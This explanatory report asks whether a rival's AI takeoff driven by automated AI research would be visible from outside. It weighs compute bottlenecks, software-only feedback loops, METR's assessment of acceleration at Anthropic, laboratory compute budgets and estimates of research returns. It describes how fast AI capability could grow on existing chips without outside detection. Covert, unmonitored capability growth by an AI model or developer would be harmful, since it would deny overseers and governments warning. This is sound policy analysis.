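# Would a rival's AI takeoff be visible from outside? Compute limits, experiments and the possibility of reassurance

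## What an AI takeoff is and what it would need

An AI takeoff is a period in which AI capability accelerates sharply because AI systems do much of the research that improves AI. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could design a better successor, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. This was a thought experiment for decades, but by late 2026 leading American laboratories were publishing figures on how much of their research their models do.

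For a government whose rival has such laboratories, the practical question is what would be visible from outside if the rival were automating AI research. New data centres, power lines and chip orders leave traces, or signatures, that analysts can use to infer activity. A better training method running on chips the rival already owns might leave almost none. How much a takeoff would rely on new infrastructure or on better methods depends on what resources AI research uses.

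### The inputs to AI research

A laboratory makes a better model from five inputs: human labour, AI labour, compute for experiments, compute for a final training run, and data. (Compute means the work that AI chips do, or the stock of chips itself.) *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) traces how these inputs feed into one another. The lead author works at METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, and most of the co-authors are at American universities.

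Human researchers propose changes to a model's design or training procedure, write the code and interpret the results. AI systems can do part of this work. How much they contribute depends on how capable they are and how much inference compute (chip time for running trained models) the laboratory gives them. Experiment compute is the chip time for test runs. Typically a team trains small models with and without a proposed change, compares them, and repeats the comparison at larger sizes if the change still helps.

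This work produces algorithmic efficiency, which Cunningham and colleagues define as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given capability. If half the compute now suffices, efficiency has doubled. They give the example of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019. The compute needed to match its performance in initial training fell by a factor of about 700 between 2019 and 2026, or roughly 2.5 times a year. Other estimates they collect range from 1.5 times a year for the initial training of small models to 10 times a year for the whole training process, so even this basic rate is uncertain.

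Efficiency, data and the compute used in the final training run together determine how capable the new model is. In that run, developers apply at full scale the methods that passed testing. If AI systems do part of the research, the new model then does that part better, which helps improve the next model. A shortage of data may or may not slow this process. Cunningham and colleagues cite one argument that most algorithmic progress is progress in data, and another that most of it lets developers get more out of existing data. If the second is right, a shortage is unlikely.

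Final training runs use a small share of research compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate from Epoch AI, a research organisation, that 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to final runs and 90% to experiments, with similar ratios at Chinese companies. They found no data on how much compute it takes to run AI researchers. The closest evidence is OpenAI's statement in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. That share could still be modest, because OpenAI gave only the growth rate and the starting share may have been tiny.

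Speeding up one of these inputs helps only until the others limit progress. Suppose coding takes half of a project's time and waiting for experiments takes the other half. An AI system that codes instantly would make the project twice as fast, and no further improvement in coding would make it any faster. Engineers call this Amdahl's law. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has already encountered such a limit. As Claude wrote more of the company's code, human review became the constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. A laboratory can work around the limit to some extent by having AI do the review as well, or by choosing its experiments more carefully. A large part of the dispute over takeoff is about how far these workarounds can go.

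### Three feedback loops

Better AI can speed up AI progress by improving software, improving chips, or making more chips. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from Forethought, a nonprofit that studies rapid AI progress, treats these as separate feedback loops. The loops differ a good deal in the physical changes they require.

In the software loop, AI systems improve training algorithms, data and the techniques that developers apply after initial training. This needs no new hardware, because the laboratory divides its existing chips between running AI researchers, testing their ideas and training the next model. If the loop is strong enough to drive a takeoff while the stock of chips stays fixed, the result is a software-only takeoff, which many writers call a software intelligence explosion. It would still need a large stock of chips at the start, so Forethought thought it most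 likely to happen in the United States, which had most of the world's AI compute.

In the chip technology loop, AI takes over the research and design work of firms such as Nvidia, which designs AI chips, TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML, which builds the lithography machines that chip factories use. The number of factories can stay the same, but they have to produce new chips, and data centres have to install them. A factory can often start printing a new Nvidia design without delay, whereas a better ASML machine must first be built and installed. Much of this supply chain is in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, so a takeoff that relied on it would involve several countries.

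In the chip production loop, which is the broadest, AI systems and robots mine the materials and build and run the factories, and the new chips power more AI systems that design better robots. Forethought expects this kind of takeoff to favour countries that can expand industry quickly, such as China and the Gulf states.

| Loop | Main delay in each cycle | Chance that the loop can sustain acceleration alone | Room to grow before physical limits |
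|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a leading model; less for later refinements | About 50% | About 12 orders of magnitude |
| Chip technology | Months to adapt factories, then many months to print a new stock of chips | About 65% | About 6 orders of magnitude |
| Chip production | Years to build a factory | About 80% | About 5 orders of magnitude, using energy captured on Earth |

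The last column measures effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Forethought calls the numbers very rough, and the probabilities leave out regulation, war and anything else people might do to slow the process. The figures are best read as a ranking. The loop that needs the least construction is also the fastest, but its strength is the most uncertain.

The loops could also follow one another. In Forethought's gradual scenario, software and chip design are too weak to sustain acceleration, and progress speeds up only as industry expands. In the bumpy scenario, software alone drives a rapid takeoff until effective compute has grown about a thousandfold. Progress then slows, and hardware follows later. In the rapid scenario, software yields a millionfold gain or more over months, and the resulting AI shortens chipmaking delays enough to avoid a noticeable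 pause. A government watching for construction would see plenty of it in the gradual scenario, but in the other two, construction might begin only after much of the software progress had happened.

Another, more ordinary route is for a better model to earn more revenue, which buys the chips and data to make a still better model. This doesn't require AI to design or manufacture chips. Cunningham and colleagues call this an economic feedback loop and consider it self-evident that it already operates within AI companies. It is also fairly visible from outside, because someone has to order, deliver and power the chips.

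### Automation, acceleration and explosion

Cunningham and colleagues give separate definitions of the automation of research, the acceleration of progress and an intelligence explosion. Writers on takeoff often treat the three as one event.

R&D automatability is the point at which AI can autonomously make technological improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers, at equal cost. The term describes an ability, so a laboratory could have it and still employ people because adoption is slow or regulators insist. Self-sustaining acceleration means that AI systems are enough to keep progress accelerating without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. An intelligence explosion, in the strict sense, means that capability goes to infinity in finite time. This can happen in an equation, but in the real world physical limits would slow the growth.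 Forethought uses the phrase more loosely, for AI progress that a feedback loop has made very fast, so people who disagree about the odds of an explosion may only be using different definitions.

Automation can fail to cause an intelligence explosion, though Good wrote that it "unquestionably" would. Ideas may become harder to find, or a scarce input may hold the loop back. According to Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), growth accelerates only if each doubling of cumulative inputs more than doubles the output. Otherwise, automation brings an initial jump in speed, and then progress slows. Cunningham and colleagues' rough calibration put AI research below the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration in September 2026, but moving towards it.

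Acceleration can also arrive before full automation. METR (2026) argued in May that the argument in Anthropic's February risk report missed this possibility. An acceleration may also be real but short. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", because AI will help with some parts of model-building much more than others. For example, kernels are the low-level programs that carry out a model's arithmetic on a chip. If a kernel already runs at 50% efficiency, AI can at most double its speed, and any further gain has to come from elsewhere.

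A takeoff does not require any of the three in full. It could come from AI systems that do much of the research alongside human colleagues, with a growing stock of chips. The definitions still matter to an outside observer, because self-sustaining acceleration can by definition proceed without more chips and so would be the least visible in satellite images.

### Research automation by late 2026

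Both leading American laboratories have published claims about their own progress. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). That figure is for August, up from under 1% in February, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. OpenAI announced the same month that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks of a few days' length under human direction. It aims to have a full AI researcher by March 2028. Both companies measured themselves on scales they devised, and neither result translates directly into a rate of progress.

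An outside check on Anthropic followed on 5 November. Over about 11 weeks, METR examined internal benchmark scores and training data and interviewed around 15 members of staff. Its central estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3, according to a passage quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* by the blogger thezvi. Scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

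METR attributed most of the current acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it. This is probably the most important finding so far about visibility, because Anthropic roughly doubled its pace and a rival who tracked only the growth of its training runs would have missed the cause. Anthropic's stock of chips could still have grown throughout, as could the share it gave to experiments or to AI researchers.

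The assessment also shows that automation and progress are only loosely connected. According to The Indian Express, staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model reported in informal polls that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. The company's overall pace had only doubled. Such self-reports tend to be too high, but a gap of that size is also roughly what one would expect if AI speeds up some parts of research and not others.

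Outsiders could have seen little of this. The models behind the acceleration were unreleased, and their training runs finished between July and October. In 2025 most of the researchers interviewed for Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* thought laboratories' best internal models were only one release ahead of the public. Tom Davidson, a senior fellow at Forethought, warned in the same article that companies might start to hold models back once internal systems drove most of their research. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR judged Anthropic's public risk report of August to have understated the acceleration under way at the time. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but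 found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

Readers cannot fully check any of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Anthropic had argued in June that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that the evidence has to come from inside the companies. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in November that outsiders and policy makers struggle to judge the speed of research because most of it happens within the laboratories. METR had an invitation, internal data and help from Anthropic's staff,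 none of which a foreign government would normally have, and it still could not narrow its estimate of the acceleration beyond a range of 1.3 to 3 times.

### Four questions that decide the answer

The two camps disagree most sharply about whether experiments limit research. Ege Erdil, co-founder of the start-up Mechanize, told Transformer that automating the research effort would not by itself drive enormous progress. Davidson, who takes a software-only takeoff seriously, called limited compute the strongest objection to it. If experiments are the limit, a state that wants a takeoff has to acquire more chips. METR saw no evidence that Anthropic would face a significant bottleneck over the next 12 months, but its view changed several times as data came in, and it was not confident.

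Even with enough experiments, the size of training runs could limit progress. Some algorithmic improvements yield large gains only in large training runs. If most do, software progress on a fixed stock of chips would eventually stall until more hardware made bigger runs possible.

The remaining questions are what outsiders can detect, whether they can interpret it correctly, and how much warning time they would have. Interpretation is difficult because a new data centre may serve either paying customers or AI researchers. Warning time is the time between detecting a takeoff and the point at which a response would come too late. A chip factory takes years to build and a new model takes about three months to train, so a government that learned to recognise the signs of a takeoff might have years to act on them, or might recognise them only after it was over.

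## The case that experiments and new hardware would make a takeoff visible

Some analysts expect a takeoff to be visible because AI research depends on test runs. Researchers can rarely tell in advance whether a change to a model will help, so they have to test it. If that remains true when AI systems do the research, a country that wants to keep accelerating will need many more chips, which other states could see arriving.

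### The argument in five steps

Set out in full, the argument runs as follows:

1. AI researchers produce far more ideas for improving AI than human researchers do.
2. Each idea needs test runs before anyone knows whether it works.
3. If experiment compute is fixed, ideas arrive faster than the chips can test them, and a queue forms.
4. To keep accelerating, the project therefore has to add chips and power.
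5. Chips and power on that scale leave signatures that outsiders can detect.

Few authors argue both that a takeoff would need more hardware and that the hardware would be visible from outside. A blog post from Epoch AI, quoted in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), argues that if experiments and insight are complements, so that more of one is worth little without more of the other, an acceleration driven by software lasts only until compute runs short. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that governments can regulate AI through its chips, partly because large collections of chips are easy to detect, but it doesn't argue that a takeoff would need more chips. Combining the two arguments gives a stronger conclusion than either source defends.

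The claim about ideas is a forecast. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), who include staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, estimate that the chips available to one leading developer could run AI systems equivalent to at least millions of top human researchers. The estimate assumes that these systems match experts at AI research and cost about as much to run as today's systems. Someone who expects a visible takeoff can accept this estimate, since a larger AI workforce would make the shortage of experiments worse.

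Research ideas generally need test runs today, but it is less clear how many a very good researcher would need. Chan and colleagues point to evidence that AI systems can already, in some situations, predict better than human experts which research ideas will work. A laboratory that discards bad ideas before testing them needs fewer chips for each discovery.

The claim about the queue is the most contested. In the sceptical view, which Forethought describes and then replies to, a laboratory can use its experiment compute more carefully for a while, but eventually extra AI researchers achieve little. Ideas also become harder to find, so each advance takes more experiments than the last. With a fixed stock of chips, progress would then slow down rather than settle at a new, higher speed. How soon this happens depends on how easily researchers can substitute for experiments, and Epoch AI's writers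 knew of no good estimate of this elasticity in AI research. It also depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. If they must grow in proportion, Chan and colleagues write, the limited data suggest that software alone cannot produce an intelligence explosion. They call the evidence on compute mixed.

A queue of experiments implies a need for more chips only if the project has no spare compute and no better way to shorten the queue. Cunningham and colleagues note that algorithmic progress has so far depended on continued growth in compute, which gives the inference some support. But chips and methods improved over the same years, so we cannot tell from the record how fast methods would have improved without new chips.

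Ordinary growth in chip supply might not meet the demand for experiments either. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total supply of AI chips grows about 3.3 times a year, which means a hundredfold increase takes almost four years. Chan and colleagues calculate that, after full automation, efficiency gains at the current pace would multiply the AI research workforce a hundredfold over "months or years". If that took only months, a developer would have to expand its computing capacity well beyond its normal plans to run its AI researchers' experiments.

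The best-supported part of the case is that new hardware would leave visible signs. Large-scale AI work often takes thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that uses a lot of power. Sastry and colleagues point out that a few firms dominate several key steps in making those chips, so there are few places where a large order could go unnoticed. Algorithms and trained models, by contrast, are easy to copy and share. Large sites are conspicuous, though it is harder to say how much computing power a determined state could hide.

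Girish Sastry and Yoshua Bengio, who co-wrote that paper, also co-wrote Chan and colleagues' article, which warns that AI research could be substantially automated without outsiders seeing it. The two positions are compatible, because an observer may count a rival's chips correctly and still not know what the chips are computing.

### How laboratories divide their compute

Laboratory budgets give some idea of how much experiments cost. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, and that final training runs accounted for about a tenth of it.

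The $5 billion comes from press reports about documents that OpenAI shared with investors in September 2024. They gave $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, the cost of which OpenAI was spreading over several years in its accounts. Epoch AI guessed that "several" meant two, so it counted $2 billion for research compute in 2024. It added this to the training figure because it did not know how OpenAI separated training from research. The figures for the last quarter of 2024 were projections.

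Epoch AI had to estimate the costs of the final runs from outside. For GPT-4.5, probably the most expensive model of the period, it multiplied the number of chips by the length of the run and the hourly rental price. Its ranges were 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 processors, 90 to 165 days, and $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The low values give a cost of about $130 million and the high values about $1.2 billion. All three are unlikely to be at the same extreme, but the range for this one model is wide enough to change the overall share considerably. The chip count drew partly on satellite images of a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona. Outsiders could therefore learn something about a training run from the building that housed it, although the highest estimate of the chip count was 2.5 times the lowest.

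OpenAI might have been unusual, so Denain and Wu (2026) looked at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. They used the documents that both companies published when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026.

| Company | Period | Spending on R&D compute | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
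| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The Chinese companies' total spending comes from their filings, but the cost of their final runs is again an estimate. Denain and Wu divided the number of arithmetic operations in each model's training by the number an Nvidia H800 chip can perform in an hour at realistic levels of use. They multiplied the resulting chip-hours by a rental price and repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different assumptions. They also matched each spending period to models released a quarter later, since companies pay for a model's development months before its release.

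MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on one product, the video model Hailuo 02. Denain and Wu estimate that it cost between $5 million and $51 million to train, and their middle estimate of $18 million is about 40% of MiniMax's total for final runs. Without the Hailuo models, the company's share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% interval from 6.4% to 23.5%, but this understates the true share because the total still includes research spending on Hailuo. Z.ai's share for final runs is probably too high. Its filing reports what it paid outside providers for compute but does not separately report spending on its own research hardware, so its real R&D total may be larger.

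The pattern is reasonably consistent across three companies of very different sizes. Besides testing ideas, Denain and Wu include in the other 80 or 90% generating synthetic training data and training models that the companies never released, so the 90% figure for OpenAI's experiments is better read as an upper limit. Experiments' share of spending also overstates their share of computation, because chips sit idle between experiments and during debugging, whereas developers keep them busy in a final run.

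Laboratories find high spending on experiments worthwhile while researchers are scarce and expensive. Even a precise figure for that spending would not show how well a laboratory could economise on experiments if it had almost unlimited research labour and could not buy more chips. Still, forecasters who expect a fast takeoff also set aside much of their compute for experiments. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a 2025 scenario in which AI systems rapidly take over AI research, allocates 35% of the leading company's compute to research experiments and only 5 to 10% to running the AI researchers.

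The argument may also apply less to a country that is behind. Denain and Wu reasoned that a trailing company can learn from the leaders which ideas work, skip much of the testing and spend more of its budget on final runs. MiniMax's share fits this reasoning and Z.ai's does not, but three companies are too few to settle the question. If the reasoning is right, a rival could catch up with fewer experiments than the leader needed, and the shortage would not fully affect it until it had nobody left to copy.

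### A takeoff that pays for its own hardware

A takeoff might also depend on new hardware for economic reasons. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which ideas become harder to find, so steady progress normally requires ever more research. Automating research can offset this through two channels, one technological and one economic. In the first, research and automation in one sector make research in other sectors more productive, as when better chips help engineers run better chip-design tools. In the second, higher output pays for more research, which raises output again. Growth becomes explosive, meaning that the growth rate itself keeps rising, if the two channels together are strong enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

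Cunningham and colleagues apply this framework to AI development and reduce the condition to a sum of three loops:

software loop + training loop + research-compute loop > 1

Each term measures how strongly a small proportional gain in one quantity feeds back to that same quantity through the loop. The other two terms split the economic loop according to how the extra output is used. In the training loop, it goes to training compute and data, which directly make AI more capable. In the research-compute loop, it goes to experiments and running time for AI researchers, which lead to better algorithms.

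Suppose, with invented numbers, that the software loop has a strength of 0.7 and the other two loops have 0.2 each. Software progress on a fixed stock of chips would fade, because 0.7 is less than 1. Including the purchases brings the total to 1.1, so progress would accelerate. If AI had no effect on output, only the software loop would remain. The formula assumes that stocks of compute and data grow in proportion to output, which is a considerable simplification because chip factories take years to build.

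Davidson and his co-authors also ran a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress, assuming full automation of software research and only 5% automation in other sectors. The simulated economy reached a singularity, the point at which the equations give infinite growth, within six years. This result held even when some tasks resisted automation, as long as automation of the remaining tasks advanced quickly enough. The six-year figure is best read as a sign of how strongly the channels could reinforce each other.

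The economic channel would be hard to conceal because it depends on purchases, which are already large. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. Industry-wide capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI argues that continued scaling would require companies to build computing capacity even faster, which would cause dramatic economic changes. If a country followed this path for several years, the effects would be visible in its investment and electricity figures and in satellite images.

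Davidson and colleagues studied when growth becomes explosive, so the inference about visibility goes beyond their result. Their simulation also includes fully automated software research, which needs no construction, so it cannot show that software would fail to produce explosive growth without the economic channel. Cunningham and colleagues expect the larger economic loops to be slower than the loop within AI research, so the economic signs of a takeoff could come late.

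### The chips already installed

The most immediate objection to the five-step argument is that leading developers already have enormous stocks of chips. Epoch AI converted the power capacity that OpenAI disclosed for its data centres into the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100 chips. Chan and colleagues estimate that a leading developer's current stock could run millions of AI researchers without any new buildings. A government could also reassign chips from other uses, since most of the world's AI compute probably does not go to the leading developers. The data centres would already have been built, and a rival would have taken their construction for ordinary growth.

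Defenders of the compute limit can reply that such a stock would soon be fully used. Suppose a developer with 1.7 million H100-equivalents gives 35% of them to experiments, as in AI 2027's forecast. That is about 600,000, which would give 200 each to 3,000 human researchers, a plausible number for a large laboratory, but only 0.6 each to a million AI researchers. The AI researchers would have to wait their turn or learn far more from each hour of chip time, and further improvements in how they used the chips would probably be harder to find than the first ones.

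Even if this reply is right, a takeoff could start unseen, so the reply's value to a rival depends on how far progress could go before chips ran short. Epoch AI's writers, using an elasticity estimated for American manufacturing, thought a software-only surge would end after less than a tenfold gain in efficiency, though Forethought could not reconstruct how they reached that figure. Cunningham and colleagues give a rate of progress of 2.5 times a year for initial training, at which a tenfold gain would take about two and a half years. At the highest rate they cite for the whole training process, it would take one year. A tenfold gain would be a small intelligence explosion by the standards of the literature, but a rival government could still find it alarming if it happened within a few months on chips already in place.

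In practice, the stock wouldn't stay fixed for long either. A developer that has tripled its compute budget has deliveries arriving throughout the year, and it could shorten the queue with chips it ordered before the takeoff began. Those deliveries would be visible, but they would look like the expansion everyone already expected.

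## The case that better software on existing chips could keep a takeoff hidden

A laboratory might not need new chips for a takeoff. If its AI systems find a way to run the same model on half the compute, its existing chips can run twice as many AI researchers, which can then look for further efficiency gains. People who take a software-only takeoff seriously think this loop could greatly advance AI before a rival state noticed anything unusual.

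### How the loop works on a fixed stock of chips

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, counts training methods, data, prompts and scaffolding as software. Scaffolding is code around a model that lets it use tools or work in several steps. Neither new scaffolding nor a better prompt requires a new training run. Eth and Davidson estimated in March 2025 that the efficiency of training and running AI models was doubling about every six months, with human researchers doing most of the work.

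The AI workforce could run on the chips that trained the model, because training takes far more compute than running one copy. Forethought estimated that those chips could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies of a leading model of early 2025, each producing about ten words a second. One copy may do much less work than one researcher, though. If an AI system had to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people. Later efficiency gains would let the same chips do the work of more people.

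A laboratory can also use better software to make its AI researchers more capable instead of running more of them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, argues that this is often the better use. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world's strongest chess player, beat tens of thousands of people who voted on moves suggested by four world-class players. In some fields of research, exceptional people are hundreds of times more productive than their peers, although their brains are about the same size. An estimate of the loop that counts only extra copies may therefore be too low.

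Forethought guessed that, with a workforce equivalent to millions of good researchers, software efficiency might double every month or two instead of every six months. Laboratories would still have to train new models, and the largest take months to train. Forethought expects this to delay a takeoff rather than prevent it, because developers can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next run. After a 30-fold gain, a laboratory could cut a two-month run to 20 days and still give the new model the equivalent of ten times as much training. The delay would do little to help a rival that watched only for construction, because the runs would take place in existing buildings.

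Governments that monitor AI through its hardware would have trouble keeping up. Forethought notes that rapid software progress would quickly make measures based on computing power outdated.

### The condition for acceleration

A feedback loop doesn't guarantee acceleration. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the Xerox 914, a 1959 photocopier that saved researchers trips to the library. It must also have helped Xerox's own staff develop the next photocopier a little faster, but that effect faded almost at once. AI is a much better research tool than a photocopier, but its effect could also fade if good ideas ran out faster than the AI workforce grew.

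Forethought illustrates this with a toy model that measures progress in "papers". One AI researcher writes one paper a month. After two papers, efficiency doubles and the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes 6 papers and the one after that takes 18, two researchers need three months for the first and four researchers need four and a half for the second, so progress slows even though the workforce keeps growing. If each doubling instead takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the second doubling takes 3 papers and a month and a half, and each later doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before. Progress accelerates as long as each doubling needs less than twice as many papers as the last.

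Economists express the same contest in an equation. Let A be the level of software and R the amount of research effort:

dA/dt = R^λ · A^(1−β)

The left side is the speed at which software improves. The exponent λ measures the benefit of extra effort. At λ = 1, doubling the effort doubles the speed, and at lower values the gain is smaller because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find as software improves.

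If hardware is fixed and AI does all the research, effort depends only on how well the software uses the chips. R is then proportional to A, and with suitable units we can simply write A in place of R:

dA/dt = A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate, A^(λ−β), which rises as software improves if λ is greater than β and falls if λ is smaller. The condition for a rising rate is usually written as r > 1, where r = λ/β. Doubling time is proportional to A^(β−λ), so each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last.

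Suppose that β is 0.5 and the first doubling takes six months. These numbers are invented, but they show how much depends on λ:

| λ | r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Gain after one year | Time to a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 107% | 3.8 times | 7 years |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 93% | 4.2 times | 3.7 years |
| 1 | 2 | 71% | 5.8 times | 1.7 years |

An r above 1 can mean a slow acceleration, though it is often taken to mean a sudden explosion. At r = 1.2, if the first doubling takes six months, the second takes about five and a half. According to Forethought, human population growth had an r above 1 on average over the long run of history, yet the population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million. The last doubling in Forethought's series, from 3.2 to 6.4 billion, took 40 years.

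It is also hard to tell a fading path from a slowly accelerating one early on, because after a year they differ by only about a tenth. Even a laboratory that could measure its own software perfectly might not know which path it was on, and a foreign government would know less.

Software progress can be large even if it slows over time. In Forethought's example with r = 0.7, the first doubling takes a month and the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software would improve about 30-fold in a bit under a year with no new chips. By Forethought's very rough comparison, that is similar to the annual pace of all AI progress in early 2025, including gains from more hardware. So r matters a great deal for how far a hidden takeoff could go, but an r below 1 would not rule out worrying progress within a year.

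### Estimates of r from past research

Researchers can estimate r before AI takes over their work, because people run out of easy ideas too. If software and research effort have both grown at steady rates, the equation implies that r is the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of effort. This is the number of times software doubles each time the total research done so far doubles.

Forethought took most of its evidence from Epoch AI, whose *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* introduced new techniques for measuring these returns. Forethought considers the data from image recognition most relevant. Efficiency in that field doubled about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Using the number of researchers as its measure of effort, Epoch AI estimated an r of 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4.

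Its central estimates of r for other fields were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a widely used method of optimisation), 1.6 for systems that learn by trial and error, and 3.5 for programs that solve problems in formal logic. Forethought added a crude estimate of about 4 for algorithms in general, which it says to treat with especially great caution. That estimate comes from a median improvement of 28% a year in the algorithms' efficiency on large problems, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year.

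Forethought adjusted these figures upward twice to reach a best guess of 1 to 4 for r. Gains from better training methods multiply with gains from other improvements, such as scaffolding and faster ways of running a model, and this might raise r by up to a factor of two. New capabilities, which efficiency figures do not fully capture, might double it again. Forethought then cut the range to between 0.5 and 2, because the data came from a period when laboratories had a growing supply of chips for experiments, which they would not have in a software-only takeoff.

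The final range is wide enough to include both a clear fizzle and a fast takeoff. It also depends heavily on judgement, since the two upward adjustments could together quadruple r and their proper size can't be settled from existing data. Even the image recognition estimate is flawed, because it measures the compute needed to train a system, whereas the size of an AI workforce depends on the compute needed to run one. Counting researchers also ignores how good they are and whether their average quality changed. Forethought concedes, too, that the assumption that each doubling of research yields a steady number of doublings in software might rest on an artefact.

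### Cheaper AI labour and abler AI labour

The equation above treats a larger workforce and a more skilled one as interchangeable. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli (2026) of GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, argues that this makes little sense for AI research. It implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli therefore divides software progress into efficiency and capability. Efficiency is how much research AI can do per unit of compute on tasks it can already perform, and capability is the share of research tasks it can perform at all.

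In his model a takeoff on fixed hardware needs both to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, AI labour becomes very cheap for some tasks, but the tasks that only people can do hold everything up. If only capability improves, the laboratory spreads the same amount of AI labour over more tasks and gains no additional researchers. The simple condition r > 1 becomes a pair of conditions:

efficiency: λη/β > 1

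capability: λμ/((1−σ)β) > 1

When the general level of AI technology rises by 1%, efficiency rises by η% and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by μ%. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily extra work on one research task makes up for too little work on another. In this model it lies between 0 and 1. The lower it is, the faster AI has to take over the remaining human tasks.

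On Tadepalli's central estimates, both conditions hold, but the one for efficiency only just holds. Efficiency has been growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year and staff at leading laboratories by about 2.4, which gives a return of 1.07. For capability he used METR's time horizons, which measure the length of task, in skilled human time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. These had doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributed 46% of the growth to software. He then used the lengths of METR's test tasks to estimate how much research work each longer horizon would automate, and got a return of 3.45, well above 1.

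Tadepalli also drew the inputs at random from plausible ranges 200,000 times. Both conditions held in 49% of the draws, and efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80%. He warns that 49% is not the probability of a takeoff, because the ranges come from sparse and mismatched data. Forethought put the odds of a self-sustaining software loop at about 50%, and MacAskill and Moorhouse call them roughly even. These figures are not fully independent, because MacAskill and Moorhouse cite Forethought for theirs and Tadepalli uses some of the same evidence, including the image recognition data.

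Efficiency is especially uncertain. Tadepalli averaged four estimates, giving half the weight to one based on the falling price of running openly available models at a fixed level of performance. That estimate alone would put the efficiency return at about 1.4. Another, which counts only improvements that help equally in training runs of any size, would put it at about 0.1. How much efficiency improvements depend on the size of training runs is a separate dispute, but it can evidently decide the answer by itself.

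The result also depends on what counts as research effort. Dividing the same efficiency growth by the growth of research and engineering staff across the industry, about 23% a year, gives a return of about 4. Including experiment compute as an input lowers the return to 0.8. Staff numbers will probably become a worse measure of effort as AI does more of the research.

The capability estimate is less reliable than it looks. Tadepalli's estimate of how research work is spread across task lengths relies on only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours, and the longest took 18.5 hours. Much AI research takes weeks or months. If AI does worse on projects that long than the trend suggests, people could remain a bottleneck for longer than the central figure implies.

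The model counts the compute that runs the AI researchers but not the compute they would need for experiments and for training new models, so it cannot show whether a shortage of compute for either would stop a takeoff. Other omissions make a takeoff look less likely. If an AI chose research directions better than any human, the model would count that only as a gain in efficiency. The model also assumes that AI never does all of the research. If it did, the capability condition would no longer matter, and whether a takeoff happened would depend only on efficiency.

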